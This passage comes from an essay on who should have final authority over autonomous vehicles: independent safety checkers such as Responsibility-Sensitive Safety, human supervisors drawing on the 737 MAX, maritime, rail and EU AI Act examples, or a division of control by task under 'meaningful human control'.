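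### A distance that a checker can calculate

A checker needs limits precise enough to compute, so a rule such as "keep a safe distance" needs a definition of "safe". The best-known attempt to define such limits is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), from the driver-assistance company Mobileye. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) turns the legal duty of care, under which people must take reasonable care not to harm others, into five rules: don't hit anyone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, don't take right of way that others haven't given, be careful where visibility is poor, and avoid any accident you can avoid without causing another.

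For the first rule, they imagine the worst reasonable case. The car in front brakes as hard as it can. The car behind takes a moment to respond, and may even be speeding up during that moment. It then brakes, but only moderately. The minimum safe gap is the one that leaves the two cars just short of touching when both have stopped:

d_min = [ v_r ρ + ½ a_max,accel ρ² + (v_r + ρ a_max,accel)² / (2 a_min,brake) − v_f² / (2 a_max,brake) ]₊

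The small plus sign means that a negative result counts as zero.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| d_min | minimum safe gap between the cars | to be calculated |
| v_r | speed of the rear car | 15 m/s |
| v_f | speed of the front car | 15 m/s |
| ρ | response time of the rear car | 0.5 s |
| a_max,accel | strongest acceleration of the rear car during the response time | 2 m/s² |
| a_min,brake | weakest braking of the rear car after that | 4 m/s² |
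| a_max,brake | strongest braking of the front car | 8 m/s² |

Both cars in the example are doing 54 km/h. In the half-second before it responds, the rear car covers 7.5 metres at its present speed and another 0.25 metres because it is accelerating. By then it is going at 16 m/s and needs 32 metres to stop. The front car travels about 14 metres while it brakes, and the formula subtracts them:

d_min = 7.5 + 0.25 + 32 − 14.06 ≈ 25.7 metres

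If the gap is less than about 26 metres, the rear car must begin what Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call the proper response. After the response time, it brakes at 4 m/s² or more until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped.

They prove by induction that a car which always makes the proper response to an unsafe gap will never hit the car in front. The car starts at a safe gap. The gap would have to become unsafe before a collision, and when it does, there is still just enough room for the proper response to work. Either the gap then becomes safe again or the car stops, and the argument starts over. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) repeats the proof for one car following another with KeYmaera X, a program for proving properties of moving systems, and extends it to code compiled from the model.

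A similar formula gives the safe gap between cars approaching head-on, as the taxi and an oncoming car do when the taxi passes the van. Each car needs room to respond and stop, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues expect the one on the wrong side of the road to brake harder. Suppose the taxi passes the van at 5 m/s while a car comes the other way at 15 m/s. With the values above, and gentler braking of 3 m/s² for the oncoming car, the safe gap is about 58 metres. If the taxi needs four seconds on the wrong side, the cars also move 80 metres closer in that time, so a checker could let the taxi pull out whenever the oncoming car is at least 138 metres away.

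This bears on Tesla and Wayve's objection that a checker's rules are brittle. A ban on crossing the centre line would leave the taxi stuck, but a rule setting a minimum gap would let it cross when there is room, without a list of exceptions for vans, puddles and geese.

The proof holds only if its assumptions are true. If the front car brakes harder than 8 m/s², the rear car may hit it. The designer can allow for stronger braking, but the rear car must then leave a larger gap, up to about 40 metres if the front car could stop instantly. On a busy road, most drivers would move into a gap that size. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore argue that regulators should set the assumed values, since these determine what every road user may assume about the others. Whoever chooses the strongest braking that cars must allow for would then have some authority over every car on the road.

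RSS guarantees less than its mathematics might suggest. It is meant to keep a car from causing accidents, but it can't prevent every collision. A car hemmed in by motorway traffic, for example, can't avoid another car that swerves into it. The proof also assumes that the measured speeds and distances are correct. A car that fails to detect a motorcycle will calculate a safe gap to the next vehicle beyond it, and could hit the motorcycle.

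### Trains, traffic lights and aircraft

Other kinds of transport relied on separate checks long before machine learning. The systems described here are conventional engineering, not AI, but they show what a checker needs to work well.

On a metro line where trains run themselves between stations, one system drives the train and a second system checks the first. Automatic train operation accelerates, coasts and brakes to keep to the timetable. Automatic train protection, which also overrides human drivers at red signals, continuously compares the train's speed with the highest speed from which it could still stop in time. If the train is going too fast, the protection system applies the brakes, and the driving system can't release them. Engineers build the protection system to a much stricter safety standard, so the driving system can be fairly ordinary software.

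Many traffic signals have a similar guard. A controller in a roadside cabinet runs the lights, and a separate monitor measures the voltage on the wires to the lamps. The monitor stores a list of which traffic movements may have a green light at the same time. If it detects a combination that isn't on the list, it disconnects the controller and sets the lights to flashing, and drivers then have to give way to each other. Because the monitor measures what reaches the lamps, it detects conflicting green lights whether a software error or a crossed wire caused them. A city could let a learned model choose the timings without changing the monitor.

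Both checkers have an easier task than a car's checker, because the dangerous states are few and simple to measure and the fallback is nearly always safe. When a train stops, signals hold back the next one, but when a taxi stops in its lane, avoiding a collision depends on the driver behind paying attention.

In aviation, the principle is a legal requirement. The US Federal Aviation Administration rewrote its rule for the systems of large aircraft, 14 CFR 25.1309, in *System Safety Assessments* (2024). Under the new text, which took effect on 26 September 2024, each catastrophic failure condition, meaning one that would kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft, must be "extremely improbable", so that nobody expects it to happen in the operating life of all aircraft of that type. It also "must not result from a single failure".

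A manufacturer has to meet both conditions, so a part needs a second safeguard however reliable it is. The 2019 wording, reproduced in LegalFix's *§ 25.1309*, set a probability test for the worst failures, although designers had followed the single-failure principle for decades. By requiring both, regulators rejected the argument that results alone should count, at least for aircraft. They didn't trust any estimate of a very small probability enough to rely on it alone for an aircraft's safety.

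The rule also covers latent faults, the FAA's term for failures that go unnoticed. A checker may be broken for months without anyone knowing, because nothing happens until the doer makes a mistake. If a latent fault plus one more failure could destroy an aircraft, the manufacturer must show that further protection is impractical, that the second failure is unlikely, and that the combined probability of the latent faults is no more than 1 in 1,000. When the FAA proposed the change in 2022, it counted failures with a common cause as a single failure, so two copies of the same faulty part would not satisfy the rule.

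Applying this rule to a driving model means extending it. In aviation, a failure is something that stops a part from working as intended. A network that mistakes a cyclist for a shadow has no broken part and is doing what it was trained to do. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues make the same distinction between functional safety, which concerns faults, and nominal safety, which concerns bad decisions by equipment that has no faults. Supporters of independent checks want the single-failure principle to cover both. Their case is strong, because a bad decision can injure a cyclist as badly as a fault can, but the aviation rule alone doesn't establish it.

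### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of nearly new Boeing 737 MAXs are evidence for independent checks. On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board.

Software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) played a central part in both crashes. MCAS was a short set of fixed rules written by engineers, not AI. It pushed the aircraft's nose down when the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, was too high. An aircraft can lose lift when this angle is too high. MCAS worked only when the pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up, so it typically became active soon after take-off.

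The 737 MAX had two sensors for this angle, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS acted on the reading of only one. According to the FAA's (2020) summary of the aircraft's review, MCAS responded to a falsely high reading by turning the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. The pilots countered this with a switch on the control wheel. Releasing the switch reset MCAS, and five seconds later, with the reading still high, it pushed the nose down again.

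Each command moved the stabiliser by a fixed amount from its current position, so the commands added up. After several, pulling back on the control column could no longer raise the nose. An alert should have warned the crew that the two sensors disagreed, but it worked only on aircraft whose airline had bought an optional display. On the Lion Air aircraft, the faulty sensor was a replacement miscalibrated during an earlier repair.

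MCAS was a doer with no checker. It had the authority to move the most powerful control surface on the tail any number of times, using readings from only one instrument. The aircraft already had a second instrument, and comparing the two could have revealed a disagreement.

Boeing had in effect relied on the pilots as the check. The FAA did the same after the first crash, when it ordered crews to follow a revised emergency procedure for a runaway stabiliser. The second aircraft crashed four months later. When the FAA approved the redesign, it required that safe flight after any foreseeable stabiliser failure not depend on how quickly the crew responded.

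Boeing made three changes to MCAS's authority. First, the software now compares both sensors before it acts, so one bad reading can't set it off. Second, MCAS can act only once each time the angle becomes too high, and it stops moving the stabiliser while the pilots still have enough control to raise the nose. Third, MCAS now never does more than a pilot can counter with the control column alone. Boeing's *737 Updates* says that pilots will "continue to have the ability to override MCAS at any time". The crews of both flights could override it too, but MCAS kept undoing their override.

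The FAA also required changes outside MCAS, including a working disagreement alert on every aircraft. Boeing added a full checker, a monitor that compares the stabiliser commands of the two flight control computers and shuts down erroneous ones. The FAA described the result as "increased checks and balances at the system level". Its review took more than 22 months and 60,000 hours of staff time.

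The missing comparison alone does not explain the deaths of 346 people. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, found no single cause. It blamed Boeing's faulty technical assumptions and lack of openness, and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. An independent check exists only if someone insists on paying for it, and both Boeing and the FAA had the chance to do so.

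The lesson about authority still applies to AI. The designers of MCAS could have written out everything it would ever do, yet they failed to foresee what it would do with one bad reading. There is little reason to expect designers to do better with a network of a billion weights. The remedy applies less well. When its two sensors disagree, MCAS can do nothing, because a pilot is flying the aircraft. A driverless taxi whose camera and radar disagree about the road ahead has no driver to rely on, and if it does nothing, it carries on at 50 km/h.

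### Must the checker be as good as the driver?

The main objection to this view is that a checker must understand the scene to judge a plan, and a checker that understands the scene as well as the driver does is a second driver. It would be as large and opaque as the first and would need its own checker.

Jackson and colleagues favour checkers, but they argue that a conventional checker in a car can have only two of the three properties they want. It should be verifiable, meaning small enough for engineers to prove it correct. It should be tolerant, meaning it steps in only when there is real danger. And it should be sensitive, meaning it prevents collisions in a wide range of conditions rather than just making them less severe.

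In their example, lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, picks up reflections from snowflakes. A simple checker might brake whenever 10% of the laser points show something close, but it would then stop for snow on an empty road and could still miss a motorcycle that blocked fewer points. With a threshold of 90%, it would rarely stop for snow, but it would also rarely stop for real obstacles. A checker that can tell snow from a motorcycle has to be more complicated, and engineers may no longer be able to prove it correct.

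Existing systems confirm this. Automatic emergency braking is simple and rarely brakes without cause, but it often acts too late to prevent the crash. RSS can be both tolerant and sensitive because it uses the car's full perception system, which nobody can verify. Waymo seems to have made the same choice with its AI-based layer. Jackson and colleagues warn that an unverified second system adds less confidence than people tend to assume.

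Their solution relies on an old idea in computer science, that checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. A sudoku, for example, takes much less time to check than to solve. They therefore make the main controller do the hard work of showing that its plan is safe. With each proposed action, it must submit a certificate, a selection of sensor readings that proves the way ahead is clear. The sensors sign their readings electronically, so the controller can choose among them but can't invent any.

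In the snow, the controller picks out laser points that passed between the flakes and hit something further away. The checker doesn't have to recognize snow to confirm that every point lies beyond the car's stopping distance, that the points span the lane from edge to edge and top to bottom, and that no gap between them is large enough to hide an obstacle of a given size. If the controller wrongly discards the points that hit a fallen branch, it leaves a gap in the certificate, and the checker doesn't let the car continue.

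Jackson and colleagues tried this on a one-tenth-scale remote-controlled car, with confetti for snow and plastic cables for branches. The checker accepted certificates when the road behind the confetti was clear. When they sabotaged the controller so that it ignored the cables, the checker blocked the controller. The checker had 32 lines of code, which they proved correct by hand, compared with 2,162 lines on the controller's side.

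The ratio of almost 70 to 1 overstates the checker's advantage a little. All but 98 of the controller's lines belong to two general-purpose software libraries, so the code written for the task was only about three times as long as the checker. The libraries still matter, because without the certificate engineers would also have to prove them correct. The difference would be far larger if a neural network replaced the snow filter.

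A checker can be much simpler than the controller that drives the car, but it can establish correspondingly less. A paper bag and a fallen rock of the same size leave the same gap in the certificate, so the car must stop for both. A tall, thin pole might fit between the laser points and be missed. A bug in the controller can also produce a bad certificate for a safe action, which makes the car brake unnecessarily.

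Jackson and colleagues also assume that the controller can give evidence for its plans. They doubt that an end-to-end network can do this, which may be too pessimistic. Engineers could train such a network to output a certificate along with its steering command. The checker would test the evidence in the certificate against signed readings, so it wouldn't matter whether the network had actually used that evidence. Such a certificate would provide more than Tesla's side predictions do, but the method depends on a sensor that measures distance directly, and Tesla's cars rely on cameras.

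Even a perfect certificate shows only that the taxi has room to act. It doesn't show whether the man behind the van is about to step into that space, so the doer still has to judge whether he will. A cautious designer can only lower the speed at which the taxi may pass people standing close by. The checker also can't prevent excessive caution. A taxi that waits behind the van all afternoon keeps a safe distance from everyone, so it doesn't break any limit on movement that the checker could enforce.

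## The view that a human must have the last word

Supporters of human authority accept that software may do most of the driving, and many also want independent checkers, but they hold that a person must be able to overrule both. In a moving vehicle, this usually means a veto or a takeover rather than approval of each move. Supporters argue from cases like the taxi stuck behind the delivery van, where a person looking through the taxi's cameras might notice that the van has a flat tyre and send the taxi round it.

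The most familiar argument for this view is that people can deal with situations nobody foresaw. Suppose a road worker runs up to warn that a burst pipe has washed away the ground under the tarmac. The road looks normal to every sensor, but a human driver understands that it could collapse under the car, and stops. This argument depends on people handling unfamiliar situations better than machines do, so it will weaken if machines improve. Tesla's demonstration of a car working out a detour from a sign is a small step in that direction.

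Supporters also have reasons that would hold even if the machine drove better. A pilot or driver on board shares the passengers' danger and so has a strong motive to be careful. A person can also refuse an order, as when a ship's captain won't sail into a storm even though the owner wants the cargo delivered on time. If a driverless taxi company reduces the gap its cars leave when passing cyclists, every car can apply the new setting the same night, with no driver to object. Finally, a court can question a person, take away their licence or send them to prison, none of which it can do to a neural network.

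These reasons support giving the last word to different people. A passenger shares the danger but may not know how to drive. A remote assistant can refuse an order and answer to a court, but is in no physical danger if the vehicle crashes. Only a qualified person on board meets all of these conditions, which is roughly the position of an airline pilot.

### Two pilots in the cockpit

Large airliners fly with at least two pilots, although the autopilot, which is conventional automation and not AI, does most of the flying in cruise. Some in the industry want to allow a single pilot at the controls for part or all of a flight. In extended minimum crew operations (eMCO), both pilots would handle take-off and landing, but one would rest during the cruise while the other flew alone. Single-pilot operations would put only one pilot on the aircraft.

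Pilots' unions object that the second pilot does safety work throughout the flight. Each pilot catches the other's slips, and if one falls ill, the other can land. In *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*, the international pilots' federation IFALPA warns against compromising safety for "commercial convenience". Pilots also have jobs to protect, so their argument needs independent support.

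The EU's aviation regulator, EASA, commissioned a study of both ideas with money from the EU's research programme. A consortium led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre assessed whether a flight with fewer pilots could be as safe as one with today's two-pilot cockpit. Alongside the main risk assessment, the consortium produced a report on sleep inertia, fatigue and boredom. Sleep inertia, the grogginess that follows waking, matters because under eMCO the lone pilot's backup is a colleague who may be asleep and might have to take over an aircraft in trouble within minutes of waking.

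The study found that today's cockpit technology could not adequately reduce several risks. AFM's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025) lists them as incapacitation, fatigue, drowsiness and the loss of cross-checking. The final report, which EASA published on 18 June 2025, concluded that nobody can currently show that eMCO is as safe as normal two-pilot operation.

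EASA then paused its work on rules for such flights. According to AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops*, the agency will reconsider eMCO only after manufacturers have developed and rigorously tested a "smart cockpit". Such a cockpit would manage the pilot's workload, monitor their health, watch for security threats and act as an autonomous backup.

IFALPA slightly overstates the result when it describes it as a validation of pilots' concerns, "now supported by science". The study found that the evidence for one pilot is insufficient, not that one pilot is dangerous, and IFALPA accepts that this is not a final verdict. The result still matters in practice, because in aviation anyone who wants to remove a safeguard has to show that the flight stays as safe without it.

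The study gives weaker support to human authority over machines, because most of the risks it identified are human ones and the second pilot is useful largely because they can cover for the first. A driverless taxi, for example, has no driver who could fall asleep. EASA's conditions even point towards giving the machine more authority, since an autonomous backup would have to take over from a pilot who had collapsed, and somebody would have to decide how it recognises a collapse.

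### A master for every ship

Shipping regulators have gone further than aviation regulators in specifying what a human in charge of an autonomous vehicle must be able to do. On 21 May 2026 the International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, adopted the first global code for autonomous ships (IMO, 2026). The code covers cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more. According to the U.S. Coast Guard (2026), it has been in force since 1 July 2026 but is not mandatory. Infomarine's *IMO reaches milestone with the adoption of first ever MASS Code* gives 1 January 2032 as the expected start date for a binding version. Until then, each government chooses how far to apply the code.

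Under IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*, every such ship should have a human master who is responsible for it at all times, whether people or software are steering. The master may work from a remote operations centre on shore if nobody is on board, but should be on the ship if anyone else is. Several masters may take turns during a voyage, but only one may be responsible at a time, and each needs enough time to understand the situation before taking over.

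Before departure, the navigation system may not use or change a voyage plan until the master has approved it. At sea, the system may avoid collisions by itself, but the master can intervene. The override should be simple and take effect immediately. It should also be independent of the system it controls, because an override command that passes through the navigation software may fail just when the software does.

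The code also keeps the "overriding authority of the master", the long-standing power to refuse the owner's orders, within the shipping company's safety management. It extends this power to a master who may never board the ship. With no crew on board, a master on shore can still refuse an order but no longer shares a crew's danger. In effect, IMO has decided that a ship must have a responsible person, but that this person must share the risk only when other people are on board.

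Any master on shore also depends on a radio link to have the last word. If a security incident cuts communications, the ship should enter a fallback state its designers defined in advance and stay there until a secure connection returns. During that time the master remains responsible but can't command the ship, which follows decisions that engineers and regulators made before it left port.

### A person behind the wheel

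In September 2026, members of the Minneapolis City Council proposed that every autonomous taxi carry a "human monitor" behind the wheel. The monitor would need a driving licence and receive at least the minimum wage. Companies would also need a city licence (MPR News, *As Waymo test-driving continues, Minneapolis considers autonomous vehicle restrictions*, 2026).

The council passed the ordinance on 1 October, and Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed it. MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayoral veto of autonomous rideshare rules* (2026) reports that on 15 October the ordinance's supporters won seven of the nine votes needed to override the veto. The rule is therefore not in force, though its supporters plan to try again. Even without the veto, it would not have applied until October 2027.

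Supporters gave several reasons for the ordinance. Council member Robin Wonsley called it a "very basic protection" while the city worked out fuller rules, and said automation tends to displace workers. Her colleague Jamal Osman said local drivers spend their earnings in Minneapolis, whereas the money from Waymo rides goes to Silicon Valley. Waymo called the proposal a de facto ban. In MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council to vote on robotaxi regulation Thursday* (2026), a spokesperson for Frey agreed and added that the proposal would invite the state to take the decision away from the city.

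Supporters who want a human monitor for safety should drop the demand if cars with monitors crash as often as cars without them. That finding would give no reason to drop it to supporters who want to protect drivers' incomes, because the monitor would still earn a wage. Protecting incomes is a legitimate aim for a city council, but it doesn't require anyone to have authority over the car. A tax on robotaxi rides that paid for retraining could serve the same aim without a monitor.

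The monitor's qualifications also matter to the safety argument. A driving licence shows that a person can drive, but the monitor would have to watch a car that almost always drives correctly and notice the rare moment when it doesn't. Decades of experiments have found that people do this badly, so a serious safety rule would have to cover training, shift length and alertness.

A bill in Washington, DC comes closer to this. *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize* (Rogers, 2026) describes the version that councilmember Charles Allen unveiled in November 2026. The bill would let the city limit remote operators' hours, set the ratio of remote operators to vehicles and require the operators to hold a driving licence. It would also cap each company's fleet at 200 vehicles and give rideshare drivers the right to bargain collectively. A reader can support regulating remote operators'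 working conditions to protect supervision without supporting the labour rights that protect workers, or vice versa.

Elsewhere, job protection has been the more visible motive. Massachusetts dropped a provision that would have legalised driverless taxi services after objections from labour leaders, including a union that represents more than 70,000 app drivers, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars*. In the dispute over driverless trucks, critics say the trucks are dangerous and will replace drivers, while the industry says they will save lives and relieve a driver shortage. In August 2026 the Teamsters union in California sued the state's Department of Motor Vehicles over its new regulations, as Jenkins (2026) reports in *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules*.

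### Two people on the train

American railways have argued about the same question for longer. Since June 2024, a national rule from the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) has required most trains to carry at least two crew members. One drives, and the other, the conductor, leads the crew, talks to dispatchers and deals with unusual situations such as mechanical problems. The rule concerns conventional trains, not AI, but it shows how a regulator can justify keeping a person whom technology might replace.

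The FRA took up the issue after an oil train with a one-person crew derailed and exploded in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, in July 2013, killing 47 people. The driver had parked the train for the night, and it rolled away with nobody on board. Canadian investigators could not establish whether a second crew member would have prevented the accident. A few months later, an oil train hit a derailed grain train in Casselton, North Dakota, and the FRA credited the "heroic actions" of a crew of several people with keeping the fire from getting out of control.

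Two accidents are too few to show how many people a train needs. In 2019 the FRA abandoned an earlier version of the rule because its accident data did not establish that one-person crews were less safe. Under the 2024 rule, a large freight railway that wants a one-person crew must instead submit a risk assessment and convince the FRA that the operation will be "as safe or safer" than with two people. Smaller railways can often go ahead by notifying the FRA and adopting certain safety rules. A reader who views the evidence the same way in both years could support either policy, depending on who they think should have to prove their case.

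Railways challenged the rule and lost in August 2026, when the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit found in *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration* (2026) that the agency had acted within its powers and explained itself reasonably. The court describes this kind of review as "exceedingly deferential", so the ruling doesn't establish that two people are safer than one. The train drivers' union BLET nevertheless called it "an important victory for railroad safety". In the National Taxpayers Union's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds “Full Crew” Railroad Regulation, 2-1*, an opponent of the rule argues that one-person trains have been running safely and that no substantial data show a need for two.

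Cost is part of the dispute, as it is in Minneapolis. The railways complained that the FRA had ignored the wages of the extra crew. According to the legal blog Notice & Comment, the court discounted the predicted cost partly because the FRA might approve one-person crews.

The rule also requires one-person trains to have an alerter, which sounds and flashes if the driver does nothing for a set time, and brakes the train if the driver still does not respond. Unions celebrate the rule as a defence of human crews, but it gives a simple machine the last word when a driver stops responding. Its supporters can accept this without contradiction because they want a second safeguard, not a human who cannot be corrected.

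### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, requires developers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk systems are those used where they can seriously affect people's safety or rights. The overseers must be able to understand what a system can and can't do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system in a safe state. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily.

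Article 14 requires oversight that suits the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting, so a standing power to intervene may be enough without a person approving each decision. The duty to provide a safe stop can be hard to meet in transport. A stop button can halt a metro train between stations, but an aircraft in flight cannot stop safely.

The Act treats vehicles separately, so Article 14 does not by itself require every driverless car in Europe to have a human supervisor. The Act lists the EU's existing approval laws for cars, aircraft, railway equipment and marine equipment, and exempts AI in those products from most of its direct requirements. When the European Commission writes detailed rules under those laws for AI that performs a safety function, it must take requirements such as Article 14 into account. A carmaker would therefore face human oversight as a condition of vehicle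 approval, in whatever form the Commission chooses. That form could be quite limited, because EU vehicle law already permits fully automated cars whose remote staff are not allowed to drive them.

Article 14 will apply directly to some AI outside the vehicle, because the Act classifies AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in managing road traffic. A learned system that a city's junctions depend on for safety could fall under Article 14, even though the cars passing through those junctions would not.

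None of these duties applies yet. The EU postponed them in an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. CADE's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, which include the traffic systems, and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI embedded in products. The 2028 date does not by itself bring cars, trains or aircraft under Article 14, because they remain exempt.

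### Blame without control

Supporters of human authority often consider accountability their strongest argument. When a human driver hits a cyclist, the police know whom to question, the victim knows whom to sue, and other drivers see that carelessness has consequences. With a driverless car, responsibility may be spread over the developer of the model, the supplier of a sensor, the fleet operator and the authority that approved the car, and each can blame another. Minnesota's traffic rules generally assume a driver who can take responsibility after a crash or when the police pull a car over. Putting a human monitor behind the wheel would immediately provide such a person.

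The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish thinks that filling the gap this way can be unjust. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares the human in an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The human nearest to an accident becomes a moral crumple zone by taking the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it, even though that person may have had little control over what happened.

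One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open, but the light in the control room showed only that the system had sent the command to close it. The operators believed the valve was shut and made the accident worse, and much of the early blame fell on them. Neither this case nor her other main one, the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009, involved AI, but the pattern could easily recur with AI. Many people see it in the 2018 Uber crash, after which prosecutors charged the car's safety driver but not the company.

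Her objection applies to the Minneapolis proposal. A monitor on the minimum wage would sit in a car whose software they didn't choose and can't inspect or adjust. If the car turned into a cyclist's path, the monitor might have a second to react, and afterwards the police would find a licensed driver in the driver's seat. The monitor would give the company someone to share the blame with, but would add very little protection for the cyclist.

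Having a human who is only nominally in charge can also make the system less safe. If the law holds that person responsible, the company has less reason to pay for a better model or a checker. Boeing's reliance on pilots to counter MCAS shows how a designer can count a human as a safeguard without ensuring that the human can do the job.

Elish argues that legal blame should depend on how much control a person had. This doesn't rule out human authority. Holding a person responsible can be useful when they can actually prevent harm, and a ship's master who ignored an alarm for half an hour deserves blame.

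### Time, training and information

Defenders of human authority can accept all of this and reply that it applies only to authority that exists in name only. A person given the last word must also have enough time to use it, training for the task and the information they need. The IMO's code includes all three conditions. Crew and remote operators should have "ample time and sufficient information" to understand the situation before they take control, they need additional training in the systems they oversee, and the software must show them promptly and accurately what it is doing. Under the code, the companies that develop and operate the software should also be accountable for it, so that responsibility doesn't fall on the master alone. The EU's AI Act similarly requires organisations that use high-risk AI to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

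Time is the condition that varies most. Suppose two ships approaching head-on at 15 knots each detect each other at six nautical miles. They are closing at 30 knots, so they will meet in 12 minutes. A large ship needs some of that time to turn, but a master on shore can still look at the radar picture, question the system's plan and change it. If a taxi travelling at 50 km/h starts to go wrong 40 metres from a cyclist, it will reach her in just under three seconds. A monitor who is looking elsewhere has to notice the problem, understand it, grip the wheel and brake within that time, which training cannot extend.

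Time also depends on how many vehicles one person oversees. As an invented example, suppose each taxi in a fleet needs a remote assistant's help for one minute in every hour. An assistant with ten taxis is busy for about ten minutes an hour, so roughly one request in six has to wait. With 30 taxis, about one in two has to wait. If a power cut knocks out the traffic lights and all 30 taxis ask for help at once, the last one waits about half an hour. This is why the Washington bill's power to set staffing ratios could matter more to safety than a rule that only requires a human somewhere. The IMO's code similarly suggests that regulators may need to review a remote centre's approval when it takes on a second ship.

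Under this reply, therefore, a person can have a real last word on whether a ship sails, whether a taxi fleet runs in a snowstorm or whether a stopped car may cross the centre line, but not on an emergency manoeuvre that is over in three seconds. For such manoeuvres, the defenders' conditions imply that the company that let the machine decide should answer for the result, even if someone was sitting behind the wheel.

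## The view that authority should be divided by task and level

Supporters of dividing authority would give each decision to whichever person or machine can make it well. A person can decide whether a taxi fleet runs in a snowstorm but can't approve a manoeuvre that is over in three seconds, so perhaps nobody should have the last word on everything. Under this division, machines would make many decisions that no person sees, so supporters need a way to tell whether people still control the system as a whole. Most use the idea of meaningful human control for this.

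### Tracking and tracing

The term "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) gave it a philosophical definition that also applies to civilian machines. They argue that a person in the loop may control very little, either because they influence only an unimportant part of the process or because they know so little that they are just pressing a button when a light comes on. They also argue that people can control a system from far away and long in advance if it meets two conditions, tracking and tracing.

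Tracking means that the system responds to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation. A thermometer tracks temperature because its reading would be higher if the room were warmer. A similar test applies to a taxi that waits behind the delivery van while children cross the road ahead. If it would have waited just as long on an empty street, its waiting doesn't track the children's safety, even though it did the right thing.

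Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by whether there was snow in the background. It classified its test pictures correctly, but would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. Jaeger studied driving models with much the same defect, which looked skilled because they were steering towards target points.

The taxi doesn't have to understand the reasons, because "system" here includes the people, rules and organisations around the machine. If a council lowers the speed limit outside a school to protect children, a taxi that obeys the limit responds to the council's reason. The tracking condition requires the machine's behaviour to vary with its controllers' reasons and goals. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* contrasts this with classic control theory in engineering, which focuses on how a controller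 operates a machine.

Tracing means that someone can follow the system's behaviour back to at least one person who helped design or use it. That person must understand what the system can do and that others may fairly hold them responsible for its behaviour. The idea comes from cases such as drunk driving, where the driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash but is responsible because of the earlier choice to drink.

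The tracing condition requires the same person to have both kinds of understanding. Suppose a taxi company's engineers know that the driving model is weak in heavy rain but think that safety on the road is the duty manager's job. The duty manager accepts that responsibility but doesn't know about the weakness, and keeps the cars running in a storm. The engineers and the manager each have only one kind of understanding, so none of them meets the condition.

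Airliners already divide authority in line with this view. Their collision avoidance systems, which are conventional automation rather than AI, coordinate with those on nearby aircraft and give each pilot instructions for getting clear. According to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, pilots defer to the system by default in split-second emergencies but can override it, for instance when the other pilot is obviously ignoring the instructions. A pilot should check before the flight that the equipment will allow them to do their duty, and its designers should make that check possible. A taxi operator can't inspect a driving model in the same way, so more of the duty falls on the developer.

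Meaningful human control doesn't make a system good. If a company deliberately programs its taxis to crowd cyclists and its managers know what that will do, the taxis may satisfy both conditions for such control, though the definition makes it clear who is to blame.

### Four design properties

In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) turned two philosophical conditions, which engineers can't build a car from directly, into four properties that a designer can work on.

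The system should have an explicit moral operational design domain. An ordinary operational design domain defines where a car can drive, and a moral one also defines where and how it should drive. For example, a taxi may be able to squeeze past a school gate at closing time, but its operator may decide that it shouldn't.

People and AI should also have compatible models of the task, each other's limits and who is in control. If the car's software has handed control to the driver but the driver believes the car is still driving, nobody is controlling the car.

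The third property concerns authority. People need enough ability and authority to act on their responsibilities, and Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues adopt a rule from earlier research on human-machine systems:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

People should be held responsible only for decisions they have the power to make, and a person or machine should have that power only if it can decide competently. MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX didn't meet the second condition, because it had the authority to push the nose down repeatedly but couldn't recognise a false sensor reading. The same condition counts against the Minneapolis proposal, since a monitor with one second to react can't use the steering wheel in time.

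Ability includes time and equipment as well as skill, so it can change during a trip. A car that alerts its driver at the last second reduces the driver's ability, however well trained the driver is.

The rule sets only upper limits, so a company could comply with it by holding nobody responsible for anything. The fourth property prevents this by requiring explicit links between what the machine does and the human decisions behind it. Anyone who makes a morally significant decision should know that they are responsible for it, even if a machine carries it out. Investigators should be able to trace a crash to the decisions that led to it, which requires the company to log those decisions.

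### Putting numbers on reasons

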